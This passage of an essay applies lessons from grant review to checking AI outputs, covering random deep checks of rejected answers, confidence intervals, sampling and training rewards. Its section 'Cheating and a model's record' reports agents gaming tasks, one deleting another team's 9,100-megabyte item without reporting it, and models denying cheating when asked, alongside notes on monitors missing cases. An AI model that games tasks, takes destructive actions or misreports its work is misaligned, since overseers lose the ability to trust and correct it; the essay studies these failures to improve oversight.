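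CIRG also asks AI companies to report what they tried, which systems resisted attack and how much effort they spent on each. Anthropic said it had found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, and no better non-quantum attack on any mainstream lattice system. The panel counts this, together with other findings that strengthen the theory, as meaningful evidence that unstructured lattices are secure. The effort figures matter because a failed attack is stronger evidence the more effort went into it.

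### Random deep checks of rejected answers

A lottery to choose which outputs get a deep check is useful when each check takes weeks of laboratory or expert time. If deep checks take little time or effort, as machine checks in mathematics increasingly do, an overseer can check everything.

Nearly every funding study lacked evidence about what became of the rejected work. Random checks of rejected answers would provide that evidence for AI outputs. If the 21 checks in the example found eight correct solutions, the best estimate would be that 32 of the 84 rejected solutions were correct, with a 95% confidence interval from about 17 to 47. This is imprecise, but it would be enough to show the overseer that reviewers were rejecting a lot of correct work.

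The false-rejection rate is the share of all correct solutions that reviewers reject, so measuring it also requires checking accepted ones. If reviewers accepted 36 other unconventional solutions and 30 of those are correct, they rejected 30 of 60 correct unconventional solutions, a false-rejection rate of 50%. The overseer can compare this with the rate for conventional solutions. If that rate is only 10%, reviewers are penalizing correct work for being unconventional. Boudreau and colleagues couldn't make this comparison because nobody knew which proposals were good.

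The draw doesn't have to give every rejected solution the same chance $\pi_i$ of a check, as long as each has some chance and the overseer records it. To estimate how many rejected solutions are correct, the overseer adds up $1/\pi_i$ for every correct one the checks find:

$$\hat N=\sum_{i\,\text{ checked and correct}}\frac{1}{\pi_i}$$

This allows a cautious version of the golden ticket. Wang found that rejected papers with one strong supporter did about as well as papers drawn at random. One supporter is therefore a poor reason to approve an AI answer but may be reason enough to check it. Suppose 14 of the 84 solutions had one supporter. The overseer could check half of these and a fifth of the other 70, again making 21 checks. If four of the checked solutions in each group are correct, the estimate is $4/0.5+4/0.2=28$ correct solutions among the 84.

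In that case 57% of the checked solutions with a supporter would be correct, compared with 29% of the rest. With only 21 checks the difference could easily be luck, but an overseer who continued these checks would eventually learn how well a lone supporter's opinion predicts correctness.

### Intervals, objections and a named expert

Some answers deserve a check because reviewers are unsure about them. Goldberg and colleagues replace each proposal's single score with an interval and suggest several ways to build it. Two of these would suit AI outputs well. The overseer could base the interval on the spread of estimates from several plausible models, or on the range of scores that results from combining separate criteria in several reasonable ways.

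Suppose several graders each estimate the probability that an answer is correct, and that a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a correct one does good. Relying on an answer is then worthwhile only if its probability of being correct is above

$$\frac{c}{v+c}=\frac{9}{10}$$

The table shows how an overseer might treat four answers.

| Answer | Lowest to highest estimate | Average | Decision by average | Decision by interval |
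|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 93% to 99% | 96% | Accept | Accept |
| B | 82% to 98% | 92% | Accept | Deep check |
| C | 40% to 96% | 70% | Reject | Deep check |
| D | 4% to 12% | 8% | Reject | Reject, with a small chance of a deep check |

The overseer would check both B and C, whereas the Swiss funder would draw lots between them. The overseer would need to draw lots only if there were more doubtful answers than available checks.

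If answer D is correct but every grader marks it down for the same bad reason, intervals don't help, and only the random check protects it. Several automated graders could well make the same mistake if their developers trained them on ratings from the same people.

A lone objection should count for more when judging AI outputs than in grant review. If a funder backs a proposal despite one hostile reviewer and the reviewer was right, the funder loses only the grant. But if one reviewer finds a false step in a proof, the proof fails no matter how many others liked it. A specific objection also makes checking less work, because the checker knows where to look first.

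A named expert could also order further tests, as ARPA-E's directors could fund projects with low scores. The expert may have a program manager's blind spots and favourites, but these are less dangerous if the expert can only order tests, because a bad hunch then wastes a check instead of letting an error through. The expert might still be too timid, as NSF officers were with their unreviewed grants, so an overseer could give the expert a fixed number of checks that expire if unused.

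Random checks would also show whether the expert has good judgement. If the expert's picks are correct no more often than randomly chosen rejections, the overseer should spend the money on more random checks.

### Sampling before review

AI systems can easily produce more than people can read, which is a reason to draw lots before review, as some funders do. Freiraum mostly saved applicants' writing time. Saving an AI system's writing time matters little, so a lottery for AI outputs would have to save reviewers' time.

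With 100 hours and 1,000 answers, reviewers can spend six minutes on each answer, or draw 100 at random and spend an hour on each. The draw makes sense if an hour-long review is much more accurate than a six-minute one and the overseer needs only some good answers, such as ideas for experiments. Longer reviews may also especially help unconventional answers, since a hurried reviewer probably relies more on whether an answer looks familiar. Answers that aren't drawn go unused, but little is lost because the system can produce more.

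If people will use every output, checking a sample can only estimate the error rate. Suppose reviewers examine 300 random outputs and find no errors. At 95% confidence, the true error rate could still be as high as 1%, so 10,000 unread outputs could contain about 100 errors. That many errors may be acceptable in spelling corrections but not in changes to encryption software.

### Cheating and a model's record

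The examples so far treat wrong answers as honest mistakes, but AI agents sometimes also cheat by producing a result that looks good without doing the task. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, measures how often this happens. The table combines its figures with others that Eastmoney reported in *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
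|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) averages each figure over 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte item that another team was still using, and did not file a report. A reviewer who checked only the amount of free space would have approved the work.

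These rates probably don't carry over to everyday work, because a test for cheating has to include opportunities to cheat. But they show why false acceptance matters so much. At the rates in the table, the best model would cheat in eight of 1,000 runs and the worst in 628, and many of those results might look conventional. If an overseer relaxed the standard for approval to accept more odd but correct answers, more results produced by cheating would be accepted too. An overseer who uses such agents therefore needs to check random samples of both accepted and rejected outputs in depth.

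The people who measure cheating can also miss cases. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, used an AI monitor to search records of agents' actions, and estimated how much the monitor misses by testing it on cheating that people had already found by hand. It treats its results as lower bounds. NIST, the US standards agency, had people confirm every case of successful cheating it reported. That removes false alarms, but NIST acknowledges it may still have missed some cases. Reading a random sample of the unflagged runs would help estimate how many.

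Asking a model about its output is no substitute for checking the output. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI found cheating in all five models it tested on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked.

Person-based grants suggest another shortcut, trusting a model with a good record, but a record is weaker evidence about an AI model than about a scientist. Developers replace models often, and a new version can behave differently from the last. The developer's name is not a reliable guide either, since Gray Swan's rates range from 8.0% to 18.6% within Google's Gemini 4 family alone. A model may also behave differently in tests than in use.

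Even an accurate record says little about the answers that reviewers dispute. Suppose a model gets 95% of questions right and reviewers get 97% right, their errors are independent, and two wrong answers never match. When the model and the reviewers disagree, the probability that the model is right is

$$\frac{0.95\times0.03}{1-0.95\times0.97}\approx 0.36$$

This is about the same as the share of the 84 rejected solutions that were correct. So a model that is right 95% of the time would usually be wrong in the cases where the overseer might want to rely on its track record.

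A good record could still justify fewer routine checks, but it should be based on deep checks rather than reviewers' approval. Otherwise a model that had often been right in unconventional ways would have a poor record, like a scientist whose best ideas the NIH had repeatedly turned down.

### Ratings used in training

Developers also use ratings to train models, rewarding the answers reviewers approve so that the model produces more like them. A false rejection therefore loses one answer and also makes the model less likely to try that approach again. Grant renewals that favour safe projects probably have a similar effect on researchers.

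Suppose a model can attack a type of problem in a conventional way that succeeds 50% of the time or an unconventional way that succeeds 70% of the time. Reviewers approve 95% of correct conventional answers and 10% of wrong ones. They approve only 40% of correct unconventional answers and 5% of wrong ones. If each approval earns a reward of 1, the average rewards are

$$0.5\times0.95+0.5\times0.10=0.525$$

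for the conventional approach and

$$0.7\times0.40+0.3\times0.05=0.295$$

for the unconventional one. Training would therefore push the model towards the approach that works less often.

Random approval doesn't fix this. If the developer approves a fraction $\lambda$ of rejected answers by lot, an approach with an average reward of $r$ now earns

$$r+\lambda(1-r)=\lambda+(1-\lambda)\,r$$

The conventional approach had the higher reward before and still does afterwards, so training continues to favour it. The gap between the rewards for right and wrong answers also shrinks. With $\lambda=0.25$, the average reward for a wrong conventional answer rises from 0.10 to 0.325.

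Deep checks can fix this problem only if the developer accounts for the rejected answers that nobody checked. The table shows the average rewards under four policies.

| Policy | Conventional | Unconventional |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' ratings only | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| Approve a quarter of rejected answers at random | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Check a quarter of rejected answers and give correct ones a reward of 1 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
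| Check a quarter of rejected answers and give correct ones a reward of 4 | 0.55 | 0.72 |

The reward is 4 because each correct answer that the checks find represents about three other correct answers that nobody checked. The estimate of correct answers among the rejected ones is based on the same reasoning. On average, the model gets as much credit as it would if the developer checked every rejected answer.

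The larger reward makes training noisier, and a wrong answer that passes the check is also rewarded four times as much. That risk is serious if the model can learn to cheat. According to Eastmoney, Anthropic found in August that models that learn to cheat during training later misbehave in worse ways. A developer with an unreliable check might do better to leave unchecked rejections out of training. This would avoid teaching the model that its correct but unusual answers were wrong, but would do little to make it produce more of them.
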